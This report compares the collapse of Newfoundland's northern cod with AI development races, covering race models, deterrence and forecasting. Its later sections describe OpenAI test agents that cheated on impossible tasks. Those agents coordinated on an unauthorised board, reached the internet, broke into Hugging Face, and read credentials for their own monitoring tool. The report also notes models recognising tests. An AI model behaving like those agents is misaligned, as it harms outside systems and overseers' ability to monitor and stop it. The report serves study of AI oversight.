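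Tyler Eddy of Memorial University told Forward that crews were taking only 5 to 7 per cent of the stock, compared with a widely accepted standard of about 20 per cent. His figure fits the reported catch for 2025. The government's figure for 2026 is 12 per cent. Rose and colleagues suggested in 2000 that northern cod, one of the least productive major cod stocks, could probably sustain a catch of about 10 per cent. By either Eddy's figure or the government's, fishing pressure is far below that of the late 1980s, and managers have much more room for error.

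### Stocks that recovered and stocks that did not

Norwegian spring-spawning herring recovered more fully. Fleets had reduced the stock from millions of tonnes in the 1950s to almost nothing by about 1970. Governments then severely restricted fishing, and the stock returned to several million tonnes in the 1990s, helped by an exceptionally large group of fish born in 1983. So a fish population can recover from a very severe collapse, but tight limits may have to stay in place for many years until conditions allow many young fish to survive.

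Two cod stocks neighbouring northern cod have not recovered. Fisheries and Oceans Canada (2026) estimates the northern Gulf stock at 30 per cent of its limit and reports that it has been in the critical zone since 1990. The other stock, off Newfoundland's south coast, is known as 3Ps after its management area, and Canada shares it with the French islands of Saint-Pierre and Miquelon.

Canada banned directed fishing for 3Ps cod from 1993 to 1997, and the spawning stock began to recover from a low of about 35,000 tonnes. After the fishery reopened, fishing mortality jumped from below 0.02 to 0.3, a rate that would remove about a quarter of the fish in a year, and the stock began to fall again. According to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Subdivision 3Ps Atlantic Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment in 2025* (2026), the stock has been in the critical zone since 2000. It was projected at 26,700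 tonnes for 2026, 40 per cent of its limit, and the projection was probably too high.

Nobody can isolate the effect of small numbers on this stock, because so much else has changed. The stock grew from 35,000 tonnes in the 1990s but has barely grown from about 20,000 since, which is the pattern depensation would produce if a critical size lay somewhere in between. But boats were still landing 7,300 tonnes in the 2014–15 season, about a third of the spawning stock as scientists now estimate it, and fishing has been light only since about 2020. The water has also warmed, and silver hake, a warm-water predator, has become more abundant there than cod. Older cod now weigh less than half of what they did at the same age in the mid-1980s.

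In November 2026 the department reported that the stock was at its lowest level in history. It blamed record ocean temperatures, according to *South Coast Cod Stock Deep in Critical Zone* (Ardis, 2026). *New Data on 3Ps Cod Stock Shows Lowest Levels in History* (Fagan, 2026) notes that the finding is preliminary because spawning stock data were unavailable for 2026. A department scientist recommended severe limits on catches while Canada and France consult on what to do. Those limits can have only a modest effect, because fishing in recent years has removed just 2 to 4 per cent of the adult fish a year.

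## Whether competition over AI has the same structure

Writers on AI mention overfishing fairly often, but seldom in more than a sentence or two. Hendrycks lists it as an example of a collective action problem, and Manheim's model of accidental steering concerns agents in general. Few works develop the comparison, and northern cod does not seem to appear in any of them.

### How far writers have taken the comparison

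A forum thread, *AI development is a tragedy of the commons*, compares AI companies with people fishing a pond. Each company has a financial reason to build more powerful systems, and together they raise the chance that somebody builds one that nobody can stop. The original post also notes that one person's overfishing eventually hurts the others, whereas one company's better AI probably helps the people who use it, "up until a critical point". A reply objects that nobody can say what the limited resource is, how use reduces it or how it grows back.

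Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, applies the same five conditions to shared resources and to AI. The conditions are that several parties act independently, each one's push for advantage harms the rest, each does better by pushing ahead whatever the others do, all would be better off if all held back, and nobody can enforce restraint. Dasdan rates the harm that rivals do one another as low for overfishing in a large ocean, because depletion takes decades, and high for AI, because one developer's breakthrough immediately threatens the others. But after 1977 a single government set nearly the whole catch of northern cod, and the stock still collapsed. A fishery can fail without meeting all five conditions, and AI development presumably could too.

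The fullest comparison is a blog post that argues against the parallel, *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do.) According to the post, overfishing begins as a prisoner's dilemma but becomes a coordination problem, because fleets meet year after year, can punish cheats, and gain less from cheating as fish become scarcer. AI development differs because capability does not run out, the first developer to succeed may win permanently, and rivals cannot see each other's leads or safety failures. The post concludes that racing remains each developer's better choice, no matter how far into the future they plan.

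The fishery record supports only part of this argument. The post describes a collapsing fishery as "something everyone can see", but Canada's scientists overestimated northern cod for about a decade. Depletion did lead rivals to agree off Newfoundland and in the Donut Hole, but only when they had almost nothing left to catch. Fishing nations were worse at correcting themselves than the post implies, so the contrast with AI is smaller.

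Time's *AI is not arms race* (2023) compares AI competition to a crowd on thin ice rather than an arms race, with riches on the far shore that everyone could reach by stepping carefully. The ice has an unseen threshold but no depletion, so it is more like Diekert's reservoir than a fishery.

### Matching the parts

None of these writers compares fishing and AI part by part. The pairings in the table are this report's own, and some are only approximate.

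| Fishing | AI | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Fleets and their governments | Developers and their governments | Well, though AI has fewer leaders |
| Catch | Gains in capability | Partly, since people eat fish but keep capabilities |
| Stock | People's margin of control over AI systems | Loosely, since nobody can measure the margin |
| Growth of the stock | Progress in safety research and oversight | Loosely, since it need not slow as the margin shrinks |
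| Collapse point | The point at which people lose control | Uncertain, since there may be no single point |

The fish stock is the hardest part of the comparison to match. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the nearest equivalent, a "capability–control gap" between what AI systems can do and what people and institutions can do to understand, monitor and interrupt them. If capability grows faster than control, the safety margin shrinks, much as a stock does when the catch exceeds its growth.

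However, the simple fishing model has a collapse point because a small stock grows more slowly, and safety research does not obviously slow down as the margin gets thin. If research continued at a steady pace, a pause would always restore the margin, and AI would have no such collapse point. It might have one if a thin margin made control harder to rebuild, for example if AI systems did most of the safety research and people could no longer tell whether the systems were doing it honestly. That would resemble severe depensation, in which a stock does not recover even after fishing stops.

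### Differences that make AI more or less dangerous

Fishing depletes the stock that fleets compete for, which eventually slows them down. AI developers don't face this limit, because capability gains last and each may make the next one easier, so AI racing is more dangerous in this respect. But AI developers may lose less by stopping, since they would keep the systems they had already built, while a Newfoundland fish plant without cod had nothing to process.

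The gains from AI may also go mostly to whoever is first, whereas in 1969 every fleet off Newfoundland brought home cod, and a country that took less still had a fishery. If an AI lead lasts, a state or company that holds back may never share in the gain, and patience then cannot restrain rivals as it does in Diekert's reservoir. This makes racing more dangerous, but only if the gains do go mostly to the first. Katzke and Futerman (2024) explain in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would then have to bring a sudden leap in military power, because rivals could keep up with gradual gains, and would have to overcome their nuclear deterrents.

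A single developer might lose control of AI, with consequences for everyone, whereas no single country caused the cod collapse. If each developer that goes ahead has an independent 10 per cent chance of losing control, the total risk is 10 per cent with one developer, 19 per cent with two and 41 per cent with five. Rendall and colleagues think that officials might accept a double-digit risk rather than fall behind a rival. They call it "global Russian roulette" when several powers do this.

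AI is more dangerous in this respect because an agreement that leaves out one capable developer may achieve little, whereas a cod treaty without Poland would still have protected most of the stock. On the other hand, a leading AI developer has less excuse for failing to hold back than a small fishing nation, which could tell itself that its own restraint would hardly matter.

The small number of leaders makes AI racing less dangerous. Katzke and Futerman expect that only well-resourced states with AI companies, data centres and chip plants could attempt superintelligence, which points to the United States with its allies and possibly China. By comparison, eight countries fished northern cod heavily in 1969.

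AI is more dangerous than fishing because people could always stop fishing for cod, but a highly capable AI system might resist being shut down. More power would help it achieve almost any goal, including one its developers never intended. Katzke and Futerman add that a system with military value would probably need to act on its own, so people would deliberately build in part of the danger.

The forum post observes that AI helps other people until a critical point, and this benefit also makes AI more dangerous. Inshore fishermen complained in the 1980s because their own catches had fallen, but people who benefit from a rival's AI have less reason to complain before the critical point.

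Writers disagree about whether a sharp threshold exists. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) models an AI system that stays near a safe state until some uncertain property passes a critical value, then jumps to a dangerous state. The paper assumes this jump and does not model rivals. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* offers no universal safety threshold and adds that a widening gap does not by itself mean that people have too little control. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* rejects scenarios of very sudden progress.

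A gradual danger would be less threatening if AI developers noticed early harm and slowed down, but they might do too little, as Canadian ministers did when they saw evidence of overfishing in 1989 and cut the catch by too small an amount. Barrett saw an advantage in a clear threshold because self-interest alone can stop everyone short of it. Without one, AI rivals would lose that advantage, since each step would add a little to everyone's risk while most of the gain went to the developer who took the step.

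### What models of AI races find

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. Only the winner's safety level affects the chance of disaster, which is 30 per cent if that level is 0.7. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster). Capability ranges from 0 to µ, and when µ is small, cutting safety is the main way to win.

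If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the result is simple:

chance of disaster = 1 − µ ÷ (enmity × number of teams)

The chance is zero if the formula gives a negative number. The table uses this formula and the paper's formulas for two better-informed cases, with enmity set at 0.5.

| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 6, two teams | µ = 6, five teams |
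|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

Teams are safest when they know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate, and a team that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. More teams usually mean more danger, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams in the race.

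In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, it helps if teams don't know their rivals' abilities, but every team knows exactly how much risk it runs by cutting safety. The model therefore does not support the idea that an unseen threshold restrains people. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that secrecy can prevent the trust that an agreement needs.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to this model, so that the state with the better score is likely, but not certain, to win. They use "decisiveness" to mean how strongly the score determines the winner. In their formula, a state with a lead of 0.2 has a 55 per cent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and a 98 per cent chance when it is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous.

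Luck also changes the result about information. States that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. They cite the Manhattan Project, which the United States pursued partly because it did not know how little progress Germany had made. They also find more danger when safety depends on the loser's conduct as well as the winner's, because safety then becomes a shared good that each side leaves to the other. That version is the closest to fishing, where every fleet's catch depletes the stock.

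*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models states that can wait to use a risky technology until they understand it better. If the rivalry is moderate, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state uses the technology only if it catches up. If the rivals are very hostile and the state is only slightly behind, it cuts corners. Safety research can backfire in the model, because states may respond to a safer technology by deploying a more powerful and riskier version.

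None of these models has a danger threshold whose location is unknown, and no AI race model from 2025 or 2026 appears to have one either. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) comes closest. In it, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while a safety threshold advances at a steady pace, but both firms know where the threshold is. Once the more advanced firm passes it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. The likelihood of disaster depends on how far ahead the leader is, not on the firms' combined progress, so the model has no equivalent of a fishery's total catch.

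Firms can "race" at full speed or "pace" themselves to stay level with the safety threshold. Two cutoffs for the disaster rate decide which they do:

lower cutoff = (1 − g)(α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − g)α

g is the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' top speed, α is how fast a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β is how fast that profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows. The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth that two firms get from racing together instead of pacing together. The upper cutoff is the profit growth that a firm gives up by pacing alone while its rival races. The table uses α = 2, β = 1 and a disaster rate that is the same at any distance past the threshold. The units of time are arbitrary.

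| Speed of safety progress | Pacing cannot last | Either racing or pacing can last | Constant racing cannot last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Rate below 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.0 | Above 1.0 |
| 0.9 | Rate below 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.2 | Above 0.2 |

At a disaster rate of 0.3, firms race constantly if safety progress is slow, but not if it is fast. A greater danger can therefore restrain them, as in the second reading of the cod collapse, but a moderate danger may leave them racing even though both would prefer to pace.

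In this model, firms pace themselves only if they have not already gone too far past the threshold. If they have, they would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up, so they keep racing. AI rivals therefore have to agree early, while they still have a great deal to gain by going on, whereas fishing nations found it easiest to agree when few fish were left.

Secrecy also makes pacing harder. If firms can keep new systems internal before releasing them, a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing fails if this delay is too long. This differs from the result of Armstrong and colleagues because their teams choose once and cannot respond to what they learn. When rivals can respond, seeing each other's moves lets them punish cheating. Countries fishing the same stock need honest catch reports for the same reason. An unknown threshold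 would probably make pacing harder still, since the firms could disagree about where it was.

### Whether shared fear would hold rivals back

Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual case for racing is self-defeating. If superintelligence would give one state a decisive military advantage, its rivals would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded. The rapid progress needed for such an advantage would also make losing control of the AI more likely. Even if the project succeeded, whoever ran it would gain enormous power within their own country. States that understood these risks would prefer that nobody build superintelligence, and would race only if they expected others to race. Katzke and Futerman call this a "trust dilemma", and it has the same structure as Barrett's coordination problem.

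How much trust the states need depends on the payoffs. In the paper's illustration, read in the way that fits its argument, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and its rival 0. A state should then hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. But in another of the paper's examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control of its own project and a 20 per cent chance that China will go ahead if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too.

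Most of the dispute is about what happens to a state that races alone. *Why AGI is not like climate change* treats racing alone as the best outcome for the racer, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma, but concedes that it may be close to the worst if the racer loses control of the AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) develops this point, arguing that a state has a decisive advantage only if somebody in it stays in control of the AI, and that rapid self-improvement by AI makes that less likely. It concludes only that this should modestly lower the expected benefits of racing.

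Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that fear of a shared disaster does not restrain rivals once a race has begun. Suppose a rival is about to deploy superintelligence, and whoever deploys it has a 30 per cent chance of ruining everyone. A state faces that 30 per cent chance whether it waits or goes first, but the remaining 70 per cent is a chance of defeat if it waits and of victory if it goes first. Because the chance of ruin is the same either way, the severity of the ruin does not affect the choice.

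The size of the disaster cancels out only if waiting does nothing to reduce the risk. It would count again if a state's restraint led its rival to slow down or gave safety research more time. Tan assumes that the rival is already accelerating and that the winner takes everything, while Katzke and Futerman ask whether states should start racing at all. One of Tan's remedies is to share the prize, which resembles the fisheries where Norway and Russia had agreed on their shares of the catch. *The IAEA Solution* describes a related bargain, in which the leader shares other discoveries with a laggard that gives up the dangerous technology. Norway and Russia made a similar deal with Iceland, which got a small cod quota in return for no longer fishing a pocket of international water in the Barents Sea.

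*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats the trust dilemma as one of four possibilities. In the paper, two states each choose to pause or race, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the states fear losing control enough, each pauses whatever the other does. If they fear it too little, both race, especially when they are nearly level. At intermediate levels of fear, they may face a trust dilemma, or the leader may pause while the laggard races to overtake it.

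Moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes pausing attractive in more cases, because neither state can be confident of winning. This partly supports the idea that uncertainty restrains rivals, but the uncertainty here is about the prize rather than the danger.

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states could deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening sabotage rather than relying on trust. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*, a state that succeeds will either control the system, which endangers its rivals, or lose control of it, which endangers everyone. Its rivals have a reason to stop the project in both cases. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that they might use cyberattacks or physical strikes on computing and energy facilities.

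Katzke and Futerman count such attacks among the dangers of a race, because a state that wrongly believed it could keep a strike limited might start a war. *Against racing to AGI* points out that developers might learn to block cyberattacks, and that nobody knows how far states would go to stop a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer critics by arguing that no superpower would stand by while a rival built an overwhelming lead.

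The nearest equivalent in fishing is Canada's seizure of the *Estai*, which led to a settlement within weeks. But neither side's survival was at stake, and Canada could stop a trawler without destroying anything Spain could not replace.

### How the conditions for restraint apply

In the earlier worked example, two equal rivals held back if the safe total was at least 67 per cent of the highest possible threshold, while four would hold back only if it was at least 80 per cent. The contest between the United States and China therefore favours restraint more than the contest among American companies does. The companies do have a government that could limit them all, as Canada's fishing crews did, but Canada's experience shows that such a government may not act in time.

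The value of each country's present position is less encouraging. A leader has more to protect than a laggard, so China may have a stronger reason to gamble than the United States. Neither country can preserve the value of its position by standing still, because a rival's progress reduces it. The worked example also assumes that the rivals know their present level is safe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, which does not make this assumption, systems already past the safety threshold remain dangerous even while the firms pause, much as a steady catch became dangerous to a shrinking cod stock.

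A permanent loss of control over AI would ruin the winner as well as the loser. That should encourage restraint more than anything in the fishing case does, provided that states consider it worse than losing the race. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States considers Chinese dominance just as bad as losing control. A company that cares only about profit can lose no more than its own future profits, so it would treat human extinction as no worse than bankruptcy. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that the firms in their model would find it easier to pace themselves if they cared about harm to society.

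Writers disagree most about whether rivals could see each other's moves. Katzke and Futerman think that treaties on AI in general would probably fail, because inspectors could not tell military from civilian uses and would see too many secrets. They expect that inspectors could check for a superintelligence project, because it would be easier to distinguish from ordinary AI work and to keep separate from the rest of the economy. Dasdan considers enforcement close to impossible because developers can copy software and conceal training. Companies can already hide systems from one another before releasing them.

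In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for companies to slow AI development so that safety work could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the established companies. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep to a slower pace without government intervention only if the risk of disaster is high enough. At moderate levels of risk, they must also reveal new systems quickly.

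## Whether AI developers would recognise and act on a warning

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know exactly how great the danger is. Real developers would first have to notice it and then be willing to accept the losses from a slowdown. Canada did neither in time with northern cod, because its stock estimates were too high, its catch cuts were too small, and its boats and fish plants were too costly to leave idle. AI developers in late 2026 face some version of each problem, but they can also look for danger in ways that fisheries scientists could not.

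### Forecasts that ran late

Most forecasts of AI progress have been too low. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did so by less. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent by the end of the year on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems. Models reached 94 per cent by September.

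Underestimating AI progress has much the same effect as overestimating a fish stock, because people think they are further from danger than they are. But underestimation probably misled outsiders more than developers. Company leaders, who decide how fast to go, had expected slightly more progress than occurred.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported that its expected dates had become only slightly earlier. Three months later, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* moved them much earlier. All the forecasters who wrote it now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a lot. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest had put the chance of its arriving before 2029 at only 50%. The change rests mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company,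 so the dates could easily move again. The forecasts also cover only AI's capabilities, so even perfectly accurate dates would not show how well people could control the results.

### What tests can and cannot measure

Showing that an AI system cannot do something dangerous is much harder than showing that it can. A test also stops measuring improvement once a model gets a perfect score, just as catch rates that hardly moved did not reveal the loss of cod. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra, then unreleased, scored 100 per cent on a benchmark that measures how well models turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI also worried that Astra might have seen some of the material before, so it built a second test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently.

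A system's behaviour is harder to measure than its ability, because behaviour depends on the conditions in which the system runs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how readily a model attacks the computer systems around it instead of doing its task. The rate of these attacks could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. That is good news about ChatGPT, but it also means that people can learn little about one set-up by testing another.

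Models can also recognise a test. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, reported more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. If models behave better when they suspect a test, an improved score could mean that a model is safer or only that it is better at detecting tests. Like the cod catch rates, the scores would then be biased towards reassurance, and the bias could grow as models became more capable. Nobody knows how large it is. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the most advanced models are also becoming harder to monitor.

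Surveys can roughly estimate the tonnage of cod, but no evaluation estimates how close people are to losing control of an AI system. That distance also changes whenever people give the system more access.

Tests can still give a useful general warning. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) summarises a pilot assessment by METR, an independent evaluator, of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Agents are AI systems that work through many steps of a task on their own. METR concluded that in February and March 2026 these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which AI systems run without their developer's knowledge or permission. METR published this conclusion on 19 May, a week after an OpenAI agent left the first message in what became the year's most serious AI incident.

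### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given them hacking exercises and meant to keep them off the internet and isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board in under a week, and about 700 had joined the attack.

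Many of these agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon found a way to get the right answers by cheating, but they believed that the scorer would also check their methods. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check methods, so the agents gained nothing from the attack. Some agents found the board, judged the hacking unethical and left.

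The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories, much of it within 13 hours (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers consider the breach the first real case of loss of control. If so, it was a mild one, because it did less damage than even the "bounded" category on Stix and colleagues' scale involves, and OpenAI could stop the agents once it understood what they were doing.

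It had several earlier chances to understand. The table combines OpenAI's account with Constantin's.

| Date in 2026 | Sign of trouble | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents use a message board and reach the internet | One team noticed, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how much it mattered |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert | On-call staff let the evaluation continue |
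| 4–5 July | Agents' activity knocks out a shared server | Security staff fixed known weaknesses, rebuilt the server and restarted the tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board | Nobody intervened |
| 19 July | An alert flags unusual use of credentials | Staff began stopping the runs, and the next day linked them to Hugging Face |

The response on 5 July most closely matches the Canadian half-measures. Staff treated the outage as a security fault, repaired it and carried on without asking why the agents had been on that server. As in Canada's fisheries department, people inside the organisation had the right information, but it did not reach the decision-makers. OpenAI also had evidence in its records that nobody had yet examined. The company later found that agents had probed their surroundings for ways to cheat more and more often during a training run that contributed to the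 main model involved, and that the training had rewarded some of this behaviour.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that early signals "could have" led to a quicker response, and says in the accompanying post that they "should have".

OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to get from the first sighting to the shutdown. Canada's fisheries scientists took about two years to get from their committee's private doubts in 1986 to a corrected assessment. OpenAI was much faster, but it also had much less time. The cod were harmed by a year's delay, and here a day would have mattered. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face if it had been running on these tests.

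### What changed afterwards

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" and slowed down. It first stopped its most advanced models from running code or using the internet in its research clusters, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it restart. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for the latest models the company planned to release. The company held back its largest training run until 28 August. Its expanded monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. Staff now have 30 minutes after the most serious alerts to show that nothing is wrong, and the company expects them to pause the work if they cannot.

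Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety, and that the company described the new safeguards as "not a direct reaction" to the break-in alone. It also introduced them because of Astra, which had played no part in the attack. On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, at which its own policy required a pause. On 1 September it confirmed that rating and, in the same announcement, judged its safeguards good enough for release. At first it limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group that, according to Fortune, included the US government.

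Whether this was another half-measure depends on how good the safeguards are. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the July evaluation and placed tempting targets around them. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went after those targets in 56 per cent of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

That is a real improvement, but a test like this can miss rare failures. If an agent does something dangerous once in 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs would find nothing about 90 per cent of the time, while 30,000 runs would have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one case. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, and a single one of them set up the message board that most of the attackers used.

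OpenAI wrote the policy, ran the tests and judged the results, though it let outsiders examine the break-in. Wijk and colleagues, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at the company, took no payment, and published their findings five weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack. But they looked mainly at 7 to 13 July, and their remit did not include OpenAI's planned fixes. They also had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read most of the material. Harris's panel on the cod had a wider remit and worked for a year.

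By November OpenAI was monitoring most uses of its models, including all internal uses that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. The company had also concluded that isolated computers alone could not contain its most capable systems.

After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic and Meta admitted that their own systems had also gone rogue, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) reports that a Meta model in development hacked an outside system after a testing contractor mistakenly left it with internet access. Developers can learn more from these disclosures than fishing nations could from their incomplete catch reports, though the disclosures also suggest that the problem is common.

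Much of the industry also moved to protect its freedom to release models. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta signed it, and OpenAI and Google signed later. People in the field commonly estimate that such models are three to six months behind the ones that carried out the attack.

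Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, and companies would have to report incidents. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards.

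### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

Anthropic once promised to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew this commitment in February 2026, five months before the break-in. The company argued that a pause by one developer would not make the world safer if the others carried on.

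*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Its signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist.

Critics reply that Anthropic is helping to create the race it cites as its excuse. In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because the company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited the February decision as part of their case. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster.

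Anthropic's argument is strongest against a long pause, during which rivals could overtake it. The European Community reasoned in a similar way when it refused to stop fishing the Nose of the Grand Banks while Canada was still fishing the same cod. The argument is weaker against a short pause, as OpenAI showed in August when it unilaterally stopped some training. Its policy had set the condition for a pause before anyone knew which model would meet it. A company without such a rule has to decide under pressure, when a new model is nearly ready and customers are waiting. Canada's ministers also made their decisions on cod under pressure.

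### Spending that assumes growth

Debt made it hard for Newfoundland's boat and plant owners to accept less fish. AI companies have taken on far larger obligations. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), drawing on a securities filing, reports that Anthropic had about $895 billion in spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up about 47 per cent from the previous quarter, and it made an operating loss.

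The table shows how long Anthropic's total revenue would take to add up to $895 billion at different rates of growth.

| Revenue growth per quarter | Time to take in $895 billion |
|---|---|
| 0% | 13.2 years |
| 10% | 4.6 years |
| 20% | 3.1 years |
| 47% | 1.9 years |

This is only a rough guide to the burden, since the payments are spread over many years and Anthropic has other costs, but it shows how much the commitments depend on growth. Anthropic could keep selling its existing models during a pause in training, but the pause would probably slow the growth that makes the payments affordable.

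By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had together committed more than $3 trillion, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The sum covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items. In one way, such commitments make restraint harder than past spending does, because a company that writes off what it has already spent must still pay its future rent.

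Data centres, however, are easier to repurpose than trawlers. Those that stop training new models can run existing ones or test them for safety. OpenAI moved some staff and computing power to that kind of work during its slowdown, and the AI Futures Project proposed in November to pace AI by reallocating computing power. A company that slowed down alone could perhaps also rent its spare capacity to rivals. If all the companies slowed down together, they would no longer fear falling behind, but they might struggle to find anyone to rent their spare capacity.

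The commitments probably make a long slowdown harder without ruling out a short one. OpenAI accepted what it called "great cost and delays" in August. No leading developer has yet tried holding back for a year, which would be closer to the 1989 advice for Newfoundland.

### What developers can test, stop and report

Fisheries scientists had one survey a year and could not repeat the misleading one of 1986. AI developers can run the same model through the same situation thousands of times, change one condition and run it again. OpenAI did this when it rebuilt the circumstances of the break-in to compare Sol with Astra. Repetition reduces random error, though it would not remove bias from models recognising the test.

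Developers can also stop training at once, and a model does no further harm while it is switched off, whereas cod went on dying after the fishery closed in 1992. Stopping is this easy only while people control the computers, and in July the agents began to weaken that control too. According to Constantin, they read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the June alert. A developer also cannot switch off downloaded copies of a model it has published.

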